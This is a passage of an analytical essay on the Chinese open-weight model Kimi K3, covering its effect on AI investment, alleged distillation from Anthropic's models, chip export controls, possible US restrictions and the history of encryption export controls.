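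The immediate market reaction was consistent with this. Ji and Pedone reported in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that the Nasdaq fell 1.4% on 17 July, the day after the announcement. But technology shares were already falling, and one day's trading is weak evidence of what companies will spend over several years.

The better precedent is DeepSeek's R1, which caused chip shares to fall sharply in early 2025 because investors feared that AI would need less computing power. Ji and Pedone note that the largest technology companies then increased their AI investment, and that Morgan Stanley thought they might spend over $1 trillion in 2027. So a strong open model doesn't necessarily deter investment. But nobody knows how much the companies would have spent without R1, and they had far more money at stake when K3 came out. Morgan Stanley also made its forecast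 before K3 could have affected anyone's budget. The new closed models released in the autumn don't show whether K3 deterred investment either, because the labs had presumably committed much of the money for them before July.

Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that Ball contradicts himself by claiming both that the most advanced models are valuable and that open weights will destroy the investment needed to build them. Stout reasons that if customers will pay for these models, free substitutes pose little threat, and that if customers won't, the extra quality wasn't worth the price and the market is working as it should.

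But Ball can say both if a model's value doesn't last long enough to recover its training cost. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $200 million a month above its running costs until an open model catches up, after which it earns almost nothing. The lab breaks even after five months. It makes $200 million if its lead lasts six months but loses $400 million if the lead lasts three, even though customers value the model equally during the lead in both cases. The example exaggerates, since real models still earn something after open ones match them. Still, Lambert thought K3 might be only three months behind, while Mowshowitz's best guess was six, and that difference could plausibly decide whether a training run makes money.

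Lambert may have the strongest reply to Ball at this step. He argues that slower investment at the frontier would be good. Open models make AI of a given quality cheaper, and businesses can adapt them to specialised work. He expects this to start slowly and perhaps eventually matter more than the labs' own products. Slower progress would also give people more time to deal with dangerous new abilities, and a few companies would have less control over the technology. He still wants American companies to keep making the best models, and he admits that adaptable models won't be much use if closed ones get too far ahead.

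Whether Lambert is right depends on what someone wants from AI. If the next generation of models arrives two years late, people who hope it will cure diseases lose something, while those who worry about losing control of it may be glad of the delay. Ball and Lambert agree about the direction of the effect but disagree about whether to welcome it, so price data cannot settle their disagreement.

### From less investment to state provision

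The third step is the weakest. Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and nobody can easily stop people from using it. Published weights roughly fit this definition. Stout points out that the definition doesn't require the state to supply the good, and that open-source software is the standard example of a public good that private companies provide.

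Using a model is different from having its weights. Computing capacity used for one customer isn't available to another, and a host can refuse anyone who doesn't pay. Companies would therefore still sell AI services even if every model were open, as eleven do with K3. The training of new models might lack a private funder, which is a serious problem but a much narrower one than "full AI communism".

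*Open-source communism*, a blogger's reply to Ball, compares weights to programming languages. Google, Microsoft and Meta all pay to develop languages and give them away, because the value lies in what people build with them. The comparison shows that companies will fund things they don't sell, but a language costs far less than a frontier model and stays useful for decades. Mowshowitz grants that Google gives away its Android phone software for similar reasons, but doubts that doing the same with models makes financial sense at the current level of AI spending.

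Some supporters of open AI do reach the conclusion Ball predicted. Tan, Vincent and colleagues, in *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), argue that open-source AI won't provide public goods as other open-source software has unless public institutions step in. Downloaded software is ready to use, but a model also needs computing power, further training and oversight, which only a few organisations can supply. When many companies host a model, the usage data that would help improve the next version stays scattered among them. Tan and colleagues want public infrastructure to fill these gaps. The open letter that Nvidia and Microsoft organised also called for the government to provide computing power for startups and researchers.

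None of this amounts to the state supplying everyone's AI. *AI as commons* also calls for public money, but it would go directly to communities that develop and control their own AI. Governments can pay for particular tools without taking over a market. For example, Stout mentions that DARPA, the American military research agency, released the security systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source. Lambert calls for public investment in testing models, not in supplying them. Bedor, Stout and Lambert all defend open models without conceding Ball's point, though Ball claimed he had never met an advocate of open weights who didn't concede it.

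### The dumping charge

Scott Galloway worries that China will capture the market, not that the market will disappear. In the passage Bedor quotes, Galloway says Chinese companies did this with solar panels, steel, electric cars and batteries by matching or nearly matching Western quality and cutting the price by two-thirds.

The pattern is real for physical goods. *Chapter 8 China Shock 2.0* (2025), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a glut of Chinese exports that is making other countries more dependent on China and giving it control of critical points in the supply of medicines and electronics.

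K3 fits the first two stages fairly well. Its quality was close to that of the best American models, and its list price was 70% below Fable 5's. But Moonshot had just raised its output price nearly fourfold, which is odd for a company trying to undercut its rivals. There is also little sign that it was selling K3 for less than it cost to run, since other hosts charged the same price and presumably expected to profit. Subsidies may have lowered Moonshot's costs in China. Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) reports that subsidies cut energy bills by up to half for some of the country's largest data centres. That wouldn't explain how a host abroad can offer the same price.

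The charge is doubtful at its third stage. Selling at a loss to drive out competitors is usually profitable only if the seller can raise prices afterwards, and Stout finds it hard to see how a lab that gives away its weights could do that. If Moonshot doubled its price, customers could switch to another host or run K3 themselves. K3's licence gives Moonshot some control over the larger hosts, but none over companies that use the model internally.

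Bedor's reply is about supply chains. When a country stops making solar panels, its makers of solar-grade silicon wafers lose their customers and close too. By contrast, a free Chinese model helps American companies that fine-tune models, because it supplies their most expensive input at no charge. Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5, and Thinking Machines used K2.5's outputs in training its own open model, Inkling.

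But these examples are all businesses that use models, and the charge is mainly about businesses that train them from scratch. A free model helps Cursor but hurts any company trying to sell a model of the same quality. If American companies stopped training large models, they would lose experienced teams and working methods they couldn't rebuild in a few months. The loss would probably be less complete than in manufacturing, since data centres have other uses and much of the research is public.

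Galloway's worry also holds in a weaker form. Moonshot can't take K3 back, but it could stop publishing new models, and a company that relies on free Chinese models would then be left with one that quickly became outdated. Thompson notes that Alibaba stopped releasing the weights of its best models earlier in 2026, then changed course in July. Lambert, who is no critic of Chinese open models, thinks China's economic planners want wide adoption first and profits later, as with cars and solar panels. This looks more like ordinary dependence on a supplier than dumping. The remedy is to have other suppliers, and Bedor thought there would be plenty.

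### Why companies give models away

Bedor uses Uber to illustrate his point about shared layers of software. Uber needs a programming framework, software to handle web traffic and tools for analysing data, but passengers don't choose it for any of these. If ten companies each need a component that costs $10 million a year to maintain, they can share the work and pay $1 million each without losing customers.

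For OpenAI and Anthropic, the model is the part of the product that customers notice, so they have little reason to share it. Other companies sell products that people use with a model, such as chips or computing time. Economists call such products complements, and when one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. Stout's example is Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows does. It became the basis of Android and much of the cloud-computing business, and companies made their money from those.

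Moonshot's own reasons seem more practical. Lambert thinks that Chinese labs would mostly like to be Anthropic or OpenAI, and that they began releasing weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from programmers around San Francisco. Scientific American suggests that releasing weights also helped because other hosts could serve the customers Moonshot had no capacity for. Moonshot still sells what the weights don't include, such as a version of K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times faster at twice the price. Investors appear to find this a plausible business, since Bloomberg reported after K3's success that Moonshot planned to sell shares in Hong Kong within six months.

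Bedor argues that many Western companies have their own reasons to release models. His list can now be compared with what those companies have done.

| Group | Motive Bedor gives | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Any popular model sells chips | Nvidia has published a family of open models, but none was among the eight leading labs' models that Lambert ranked in July |
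| American startups | Selling services around a free model | Thinking Machines released Inkling and Inkling 2 Mini; Reflection AI released Beam |
| Large business customers | Cheaper models they can adjust | Cursor adapted a Chinese model; few have trained their own |
| Google and Meta | Undercutting OpenAI's advertising business | Lambert's July ranking marked neither company's best model as open |

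The startups have done the most. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, about a third as many as K3, according to *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (2026). Its much smaller successor, Inkling 2 Mini, scored 20 on the current Intelligence Index, compared with 46 for K3.1 Pro. These models are useful, but a customer who needed K3's abilities couldn't have switched to them. In July, every open model in Lambert's ranking was Chinese.

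Amazon, which Bedor didn't mention, provided the best evidence for his argument. On 1 December it published the weights of Ergo, a stronger model than the original K3. Amazon rents out computers, so it profits when customers run a free model on them. Bedor made the same argument about Nvidia. But Amazon also has a large investment in Anthropic. Either it expected to gain more from hosting than Anthropic would lose, or it didn't think a model about six months behind the frontier would take many customers from Anthropic.

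Ergo also weakens the last step of Ball's argument, because Amazon, a private company, paid to train a model of that quality and gave it away without waiting for the state. But one release doesn't show that Amazon will keep doing so as training gets more expensive. Ergo also only reached a level that Fable 5 had passed in June, so it doesn't show whether anyone would pay to advance the frontier if the closed labs could no longer afford to.

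## Distillation, chips and rivalry with China

A laboratory that spends heavily on a closed model has to sell access to it, and competitors can use the model's answers to help train their own. US officials say that Moonshot used answers from Anthropic's models in this way, and that it trained K3 on chips it wasn't allowed to have. If they are right, K3 is weaker evidence of Chinese skill than it looks, and the United States could slow K3's successors by cutting off access to both the answers and the chips.

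### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". The simplest version needs only text. The developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts, throws out the bad answers, and trains the student to predict the good ones token by token. For each token, the training program computes a loss,

loss = −ln(p),

where p is the probability the student gave to the token that the teacher wrote. If p is 10%, the loss is about 2.3; if p is 90%, it is about 0.1. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

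MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, describes a more powerful variant called on-policy distillation. The student writes answers and the teacher scores every token, so the student gets corrections on its own mistakes. This requires the teacher's internal probabilities, which the provider of a closed model can withhold.

Distillation is cheap because the teacher's developer has already paid for the trial and error. Suppose a student model solves a hard programming task once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt takes 20,000 tokens. With reinforcement learning, it would write about 20 million tokens for each success to learn from. A teacher that succeeds half the time would need about two attempts, or 40,000 tokens, which would cost $2 at Claude Fable 5's July price of $50 per million output tokens.

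The student model still has to be good enough to learn from the teacher model's solutions, so its developer must first pay for pretraining. The teacher's answers also don't reveal its weights or architecture.

Amodei wrote in his July statement for Anthropic that distillation could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but could not make them equal or better. Lambert, however, notes that student models can outperform their teachers. The two claims are easier to reconcile if the student also has other sources of training, since a model that learned only from Fable's answers would have trouble learning anything Fable couldn't do.

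### Permitted and forbidden copying

Laboratories routinely distil their own models. Late in K3's training, Moonshot AI made nine specialised versions, each for a combination of subject area and reasoning effort, and distilled them into a single model. The American companies Thinking Machines and CTGT have also trained on the outputs of models whose weights Chinese companies had published for others to build on.

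In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. This broke Anthropic's terms of service and its restrictions on which regions may use Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. To spot this, Anthropic therefore can't rely on the volume from any single account and has to work out which accounts belong together.

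AI Under Heaven's *Moonshot, Revisited* gives Moonshot's share as 3.4 million outputs. If each had 5,000 tokens, the total would be 17 billion tokens, which would cost $850,000 at Fable 5's list price. A pretraining run on 15 trillion tokens would use almost 900 times as much text. But developers need far less for post-training, where a few billion tokens of expert solutions could make a real difference.

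In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that several AI experts called the officials' accusations of theft "political" and "reckless", and that they pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. That is a good objection to the word "theft", but a company can break a contract or deceive a supplier with fake accounts without infringing any copyright.

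The open letter led by Nvidia and Microsoft places distillation in a long tradition of learning from existing technology, but says that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns". It asks for targeted legal and commercial rules to address them. Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale operations, and wrote that the letter was asking for the measure he had proposed. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, also distinguishes between legitimate and illegitimate distillation. Axios quotes him as saying the legitimate kind plays "a vital role" in open innovation.

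They agree on the principle but would probably disagree about enforcement. Anthropic could make copying harder by checking every customer's identity or limiting each customer's queries. Such rules would also inconvenience the startups that signed the letter, and they wouldn't stop a company that distils from published weights, since it needs no account.

### The case against Moonshot

Kratsios wrote on X on 22 July, six days after the announcement of K3, that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" in developing the model. He added that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Bessent wrote the same day that he was considering sanctions and trade blacklisting. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded".

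Kratsios published no evidence with the post. OpenAI had its own complaints about Chinese distillation, but Axios reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT. Moonshot's most quoted reply came from an employee, Randy Xian, who joked that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

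Xian's dates omit Fable 5's first release on 9 June. The model was then offline for nearly three weeks before returning on 1 July, so Moonshot could have used it for a few days in June and about two weeks in July. That isn't long enough to build K3 from Fable's answers, but it might be long enough to collect examples for the last part of post-training. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) also found that Moonshot's chief executive, Zhilin Yang, had described work on K3's architecture and training methods at an Nvidia conference in March, before Fable 5 was released. The joke is therefore a good answer to the charge that Moonshot copied Fable, but it does little to rebut the charge that Fable's outputs helped.

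Anthropic's figures from February make the July accusation more plausible, since they describe the same company doing the same thing to earlier Claude models. But they come from a competitor's private records and can't show what Moonshot did after Fable's release. The most direct evidence would be Anthropic's account logs from June and July, or K3's training data. As of early December, neither Anthropic nor the government seems to have published such logs, and Moonshot has not disclosed the data, so the claim about Fable remains unproven.

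### Signs in the model itself

Without those records, people have looked for signs of distillation in K3's behaviour. The State Department had described one such sign in a diplomatic cable in April, before K3 existed. It wrote that models built by covert distillation appear to match the original on selected benchmarks but "do not replicate the full performance of the original system".

K3 fits that description fairly well. It came close to Fable on popular tests but did much worse at writing exploits and, in its later version, on tests with private questions. Ji and Pedone quote Moonshot's admission of "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They also report a rival explanation, "benchmaxxing", or training a model to do well on particular tests. A company can do that without Claude's help. Weaker pretraining would also produce uneven results.

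Uneven results are therefore weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that K3 did or did not depend heavily on distillation. Suppose they would expect results like these 90% of the time if it did and 70% of the time if it did not. The results should raise their estimate only to

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 56%.

The percentages are invented, but the estimate will change little if the other explanations predict the results almost as well.

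Lambert concludes that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree", pointing to K3's design. Moonshot says K2 would need about 2.5 times as much computing power as K3 to reach the same level of ability, because of changes to the architecture, data and training methods.

One of the changes, Kimi Delta Attention, affects how the model uses earlier text. With ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every token before it, so a million-token document requires about 500 billion comparisons in each layer that uses it. Kimi Delta Attention is a linear method, which keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it once per token, or a million times for the same document. The summary loses some detail, so K3 uses both kinds of attention. Another change, Attention Residuals, improves how information passes between the model's layers.

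Moonshot couldn't have copied any of this architecture from Fable's answers. Lambert traces the attention method to Gated Delta Networks, published in late 2024, and notes that Alibaba and Nvidia have used related designs in their models. The architecture is good evidence that Moonshot can do original engineering on top of public research, but it doesn't show how much Claude's outputs added in post-training, where Mowshowitz thought distillation had helped. The figure of 2.5 is Moonshot's own and compares K3 with K2, not with any American model.

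MindStudio gives another reason to think distillation played a limited part. It says that reinforcement learning for a frontier model takes tens of millions of complete attempts at tasks, which nobody could collect by querying a paid service a few million times. But a developer who buys successful solutions needs far fewer attempts, as in the programming example above, and three Chinese companies allegedly collected 16 million exchanges in total. Claude's outputs therefore could probably have shortened K3's reinforcement learning but not replaced it.

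Lambert's view seems more likely for K3 as a whole, but Moonshot could still have broken Anthropic's rules. The accusation is about Moonshot's conduct, and it could be true even if the stolen answers barely improved the model.

### Where K3's chips came from

The chip allegation partly depends on whether Moonshot bought the servers in Thailand or rented them. The United States already required a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going. But until November, American law didn't stop cloud companies from selling Chinese customers time on chips in other countries, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). If Moonshot owned the Thai servers and nobody had a licence, someone probably broke the rules, but if it rented time on another company's servers, this may have been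 legal.

Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, wrote that the US government was alleging both, and that Moonshot had circumvented Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. (Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the GB300.) Evading Chinese controls would not fit well with the idea that Moonshot was carrying out a state plan.

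The Next Web described a separate supply of 20,000 chips from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which Moonshot reportedly got from Alibaba, one of its investors. It was unclear where these chips were located. Alibaba told Reuters that the claim it had supplied Moonshot with H200s, a Hopper model, was "completely groundless". Semafor reported that Moonshot had assembled computing capacity from several cloud companies, so both accounts could be partly true.

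The most detailed evidence appeared in November and concerns a deal made after K3 was finished. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises financing documents seen by Bloomberg, according to which Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang for about $65 million. The servers' owner, whose website describes it as a drone distributor, had bought them from a firm that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot says the documents are inaccurate and that it has no business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records.

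With eight chips in each server, the deal would cover 256 chips, a little over 1% of the number that Alibaba reportedly supplied, though each B300 is much faster than a Hopper chip. Bloomberg estimated the price at about four and a half times the American rate. Someone was apparently willing to pay that, which suggests that export controls make chips scarce and expensive in China but don't keep them out.

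The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reported that Kimi K4 would be significantly larger than K3 and that Moonshot would need more of Nvidia's advanced chips to train it. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had said early in the year that the company didn't have "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so had to focus on research and efficiency, according to Fortune.

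The US government has since closed the rental loophole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone supplying advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that exports of these chips to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences too, unless the customer is an American company that qualifies for an exemption.

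A few days later the Commerce Department put seven South-East Asian companies on its Entity List, which cuts them off from American technology unless they get a licence. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the order cites a risk that chips would be diverted but doesn't say that any were. By early December the government had apparently not imposed the sanctions on Moonshot that Bessent had talked about, and the Commerce Department seems not to have published any findings from its investigation of Chinese firms' access to chips.

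### Whether there is a race

Many people in July feared that America would lose the AI race, but they drew opposite conclusions. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), David Sacks warned that America would lose by "tying itself in knots" with rules, including a proposed requirement that agencies approve models before release. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee, praised the November chip rule for protecting America's lead. The open letter said America would win by getting AI into factories, hospitals and farms.

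Bedor asks on tombedor.dev what the goal of the race is supposed to be, and suggests the best model, the most tokens sold, or the destruction of humanity. Four days later, Amodei set out his fear of an authoritarian government having the strongest AI. On that view, one goal would be permanent military superiority.

To justify that fear, Amodei would have to show that a lead in AI can become decisive before the other side catches up. There is some reason to doubt this, since the United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not gain permanent superiority. The gap between American and Chinese models is a matter of months. Amodei cites a US intelligence assessment that other powers' progress in AI is challenging American advantages. This is evidence that officials share his concern, but not that a lead would be permanent.

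His best argument would be that AI speeds up its own development. At the recent pace on METR's measure, a country six months ahead has models that can handle tasks about 2.1 times as long as its rival's can. If AI research sped up so that the length doubled every two months, a six-month lead would be three doublings, or tasks eight times as long. Benchmarks don't measure whether that difference would win a war.

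Bedor would have to show that no such point exists, or that a country that reaches it second can recover. His comparison with the internet shows neither, because countries that adopted the internet late could still use it, whereas one side's gain in weapons can be the other's loss.

The two men disagree less about open weights than about the race. Amodei considers it "irrelevant" to his main fear whether Chinese models are open, because an army can use a secret model just as well. That seems right for the models he had in mind, though openness had one benefit, since K3's release let American and British officials see what a Chinese laboratory could do. The argument doesn't apply to American models, because if Anthropic published the weights of its strongest model, the Chinese army could use it the same day. Lambert supports open models, but he also thinks it would be seriously risky to publish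 one that no other model can match.

Amodei's remedies also depend on the claim that China can't build stronger models than America's without American chips. The high price of the Qingyang servers and Moonshot's search for more chips support this claim. However, Fortune (2026) reported that the Chinese delivery company Meituan had trained LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, entirely on Chinese-made chips. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, said this would have been "inconceivable" when the controls began in October 2022. Despite its size, LongCat 2.0 did not threaten America's lead. But Semafor reported that Chinese chipmakers' profits had risen 2,850% in the first half of 2026, so China's dependence on Nvidia may not last.

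Lambert thinks K3 should make people take more seriously the possibility that China will lead outright, but he also gives a reason it might not. Chinese laboratories have spent much less than American ones partly because catching up costs less than inventing the next method, and a laboratory that took the lead would lose that saving. By Amodei's own account, distillation helps China follow closely but not overtake, so a crackdown on it would lengthen America's lead but not determine which country leads.

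### China's policy on open weights

Local officials shared the enthusiasm for open source that Xi Jinping expressed at the Shanghai conference in July. Two days after the announcement, the Beijing Municipal Government promoted the model in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

The central government first responded directly to the distillation charge on 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights. In the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also cited the short interval between American and Chinese releases, as Xian had, and promised "all measures necessary" to defend Chinese interests. The ministry's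 denial and its claim about American companies could both be true, but the claim is no defence to a charge about fake accounts, because American companies don't need fake accounts to use published Chinese models.

State media focused more on K3's engineering. Science and Technology Daily's *Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026) argued that American politicians had either failed to understand or chosen to ignore the model's technical advances, even though Moonshot had disclosed them publicly. This is largely Lambert's argument, and it has the same gap, because Moonshot disclosed K3's architecture but not its training data, where any of Claude's answers would be.

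Lambert reads Xi's speech as a sign that Beijing sees little danger in current models. He assumes that the Chinese government follows the risks closely and would step in if it measured a serious one. A simpler explanation may be that officials had not looked hard at the risks and liked the publicity. GLM-5.3 was a harder test of their attitude than K3, because it could write working exploits. Zhipu presented its two-week delay as its own precaution, and Moonshot described its cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking data the same way. Neither company appears to have mentioned a government order.

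By early December Beijing had apparently announced no limit on publishing weights, and Chinese laboratories had kept releasing strong models since Xi spoke. Open release has suited China while its companies were behind, because it won them users abroad and revealed little that their American competitors didn't already have. If a Chinese laboratory took the lead, publishing its weights would give away an advantage, to the American military among others. Xi's promise has not yet been tested in that situation.

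## Whether governments can restrict open weights

Only the Chinese government has direct authority over what Moonshot publishes. The US government can regulate Americans who use or host K3, and can make it harder for Moonshot to get the chips and services it needs for its next model. The measures US officials considered in 2025, and took up again after K3, mostly concerned Americans' access to existing models.

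### The measures US officials considered

Axios reported that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which Axios said would effectively cut off US access to their models. But the list controls what people send to a company, not what they get from it, and someone who downloads K3 sends Moonshot nothing. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls putting export controls on imports a "puzzling idea".

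The Commerce Department has already tried something similar with Zhipu, which it added to the Entity List in January 2025. Americans kept using Zhipu's published models, and Hugging Face used one to investigate the July breach of its systems.

Listing Moonshot would still hurt the company's business, and it might affect K3's largest hosts, which need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Their lawyers might advise against signing one with a listed firm. The sanctions Bessent threatened would go further, because they generally forbid Americans to do any business with the target. A bank that runs K3 on its own machines has no separate agreement to cancel, though lawyers could argue about whether using the free licence counts as doing business with Moonshot.

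The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber director considered a milder step, an advisory about the threat from Chinese laboratories. An advisory is not binding, but a hospital that ignored one might have to explain why to its insurer. It would therefore discourage the most cautious companies and have no effect on anyone else.

The White House also considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. No honest host could give that guarantee, because a search that finds no backdoor doesn't prove there isn't one. Liability alone might end most hosting. If a company earned $2 million a year from hosting K3 and a breach would cost it $100 million, hosting would pay only if the yearly chance of a breach was below

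$2 million ÷ $100 million = 2%,

and the company would have no good way to estimate that chance.

Customers could then rent chips and load the weights themselves, or use a host abroad. A rule intended to make K3 safer would push its users away from the companies that can log requests and ban abusers. Stout, who opposes export controls on models, thinks firms that provide access are often best placed to deal with misuse. A narrower rule could make hosts liable only for what they control, such as failing to close the account of a customer who is plainly attacking someone.

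The Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect domestic supply chains. In 2024 it used those powers to ban Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling antivirus software in the United States. The ban worked because antivirus software needs constant updates from its maker, but K3 can run without updates.

Supply-chain rules would also face a legal obstacle. Their authority comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and an amendment to that law bars the president from using it to control "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a closed model and its outputs arguably qualify. The argument seems at least as strong for weights that anyone may download for free, but no court appears to have decided the question.

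| Measure | Whom it binds | What it would stop | How people could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Companies that supply the laboratory with American technology | Sales of chips and software; perhaps large hosts' agreements | Download the weights; buy chips through intermediaries |
| Security advisory | Nobody | Use by cautious companies | Ignore it |
| Liability for hosts | American hosting companies | Most commercial hosting in the United States | Rent chips and load the weights; use a foreign host |
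| Supply-chain rules | American businesses that use or sell the models | Open commercial use | Use the model privately, or retrain and rename it |

Just Security recommends that companies that think Moonshot stole from them instead file a complaint with the International Trade Commission, which can block imports of infringing goods. That probably wouldn't work either, because a federal appeals court ruled in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* in 2015 that the commission's power covers physical articles and not data sent over the internet.

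None of these measures would take K3 away from a criminal who already has it. Lambert thinks the measures would make Americans less safe for a time, because attackers abroad could use Chinese open models to probe American defences while the best American models refused to help with security work. His objection was stronger in July than in December, because by December defenders could also download Amazon's Ergo.

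The measures make more sense against the harms that worried Senator Cotton, such as insecure code in government systems and dependence on Chinese suppliers. Those harms would come from the choices of American companies, which mostly obey American law.

### When a retrained model stops being Chinese

Bedor asks on tombedor.dev whether a Chinese model still counts as Chinese if an American has fine-tuned it, or if its developer distilled it from American models.

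Congress has already restricted the American military's use of Chinese AI in the defence act for 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, the act covers DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer by name, and any company based in China or subject to unmitigated Chinese ownership, control or influence. This definition depends on who developed the model, not where its weights came from. Cursor is an American company, so its Composer 2 may fall outside the definition even though Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5. Cotton complained in his July letter that defence contractors use Cursor's tools to write software for the Pentagon.

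The Senate's draft of the next defence act would close this gap. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that section 1651 names ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, and also covers "derivative models" based substantially on theirs. A company can make a derivative by fine-tuning a model, distilling it, quantizing it (storing its weights less precisely), or merging it with another, usually by averaging their weights.

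Fine-tuning is easier to detect than distillation. It normally changes each weight only a little, so an inspector who has both models can see that one came from the other, whereas distillation copies no weights. Thinking Machines used K2.5's outputs in training Inkling, and whether that makes Inkling a Chinese derivative would depend on how officials read "substantially". If they decided that it does, they would also have to treat K3 as partly American if Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers.

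The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a numerical test for a related question, when someone who modifies a model becomes legally responsible for it as a new one. The threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original. This is clearer than "substantially", but it has little to do with danger, since people can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that computing power.

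Bedor is right that any such line will be somewhat arbitrary. That matters less for government purchasing than for a general ban, because the general public doesn't declare which models it builds on, while a department can require its suppliers to do so and cancel the contracts of those who lie.

### The encryption precedent

Bedor thinks history shows that governments can't suppress open-source software. His example is encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. His account is mostly accurate, but he simplifies the ending.

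In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email and files. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence, but copies of PGP soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years investigating whether he had broken the law. During that time MIT Press published PGP's source code as a printed book, which people abroad could buy and scan. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann.

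Netscape, which had more to lose than Zimmermann, used a system called SSL in its browser to protect card numbers and other data on their way to a website. The American version used 128-bit keys, while the export version used 40-bit keys, of which there are only 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about eight days, using roughly 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so trying every 128-bit key would take 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as long as trying every 40-bit key.

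Many Americans used the weak version too, as Bedor says, because it was easier to get. The controls also weakened security long after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many modern browsers and websites into using the old export-strength keys.

Bedor says that courts eventually ruled that publishing encryption source code was protected speech, and that the government then relaxed its controls. The main case was Daniel Bernstein's. As a graduate student in California, he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one. But the appeals court withdrew that opinion a few months later so that more judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never happened, because in January 2000 the government rewrote its rules to let people publish encryption source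 code online if they notified officials.

In *Junger v. Daley* that April, a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but left the government room to justify controls on national security grounds. The court rulings put pressure on the government but did not finally defeat it. Software companies added to the pressure by complaining that they were losing sales to foreign rivals.

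The export controls on encryption eventually failed, but for most of the 1990s the browsers that American companies exported had weak encryption, which was part of what the government wanted. Other governments might settle for a similar delay with AI if they thought the next few years especially dangerous.

### How weights differ from encryption code

Copying K3 is about as hard to prevent as copying PGP was. Its 1.56 terabytes would take around three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Lambert writes that "you cannot effectively ban digital products, especially from bad actors", and he is surely right about existing copies.

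Training a new model, however, is easier to regulate than writing encryption software. One programmer wrote the first version of PGP, and any competent programmer could have written something similar from published descriptions of the mathematics. Training a model like K3 takes a large team and many chips. Regulators can list nearly every organisation able to do it, and they can also regulate the suppliers, data centres and investors those organisations need.

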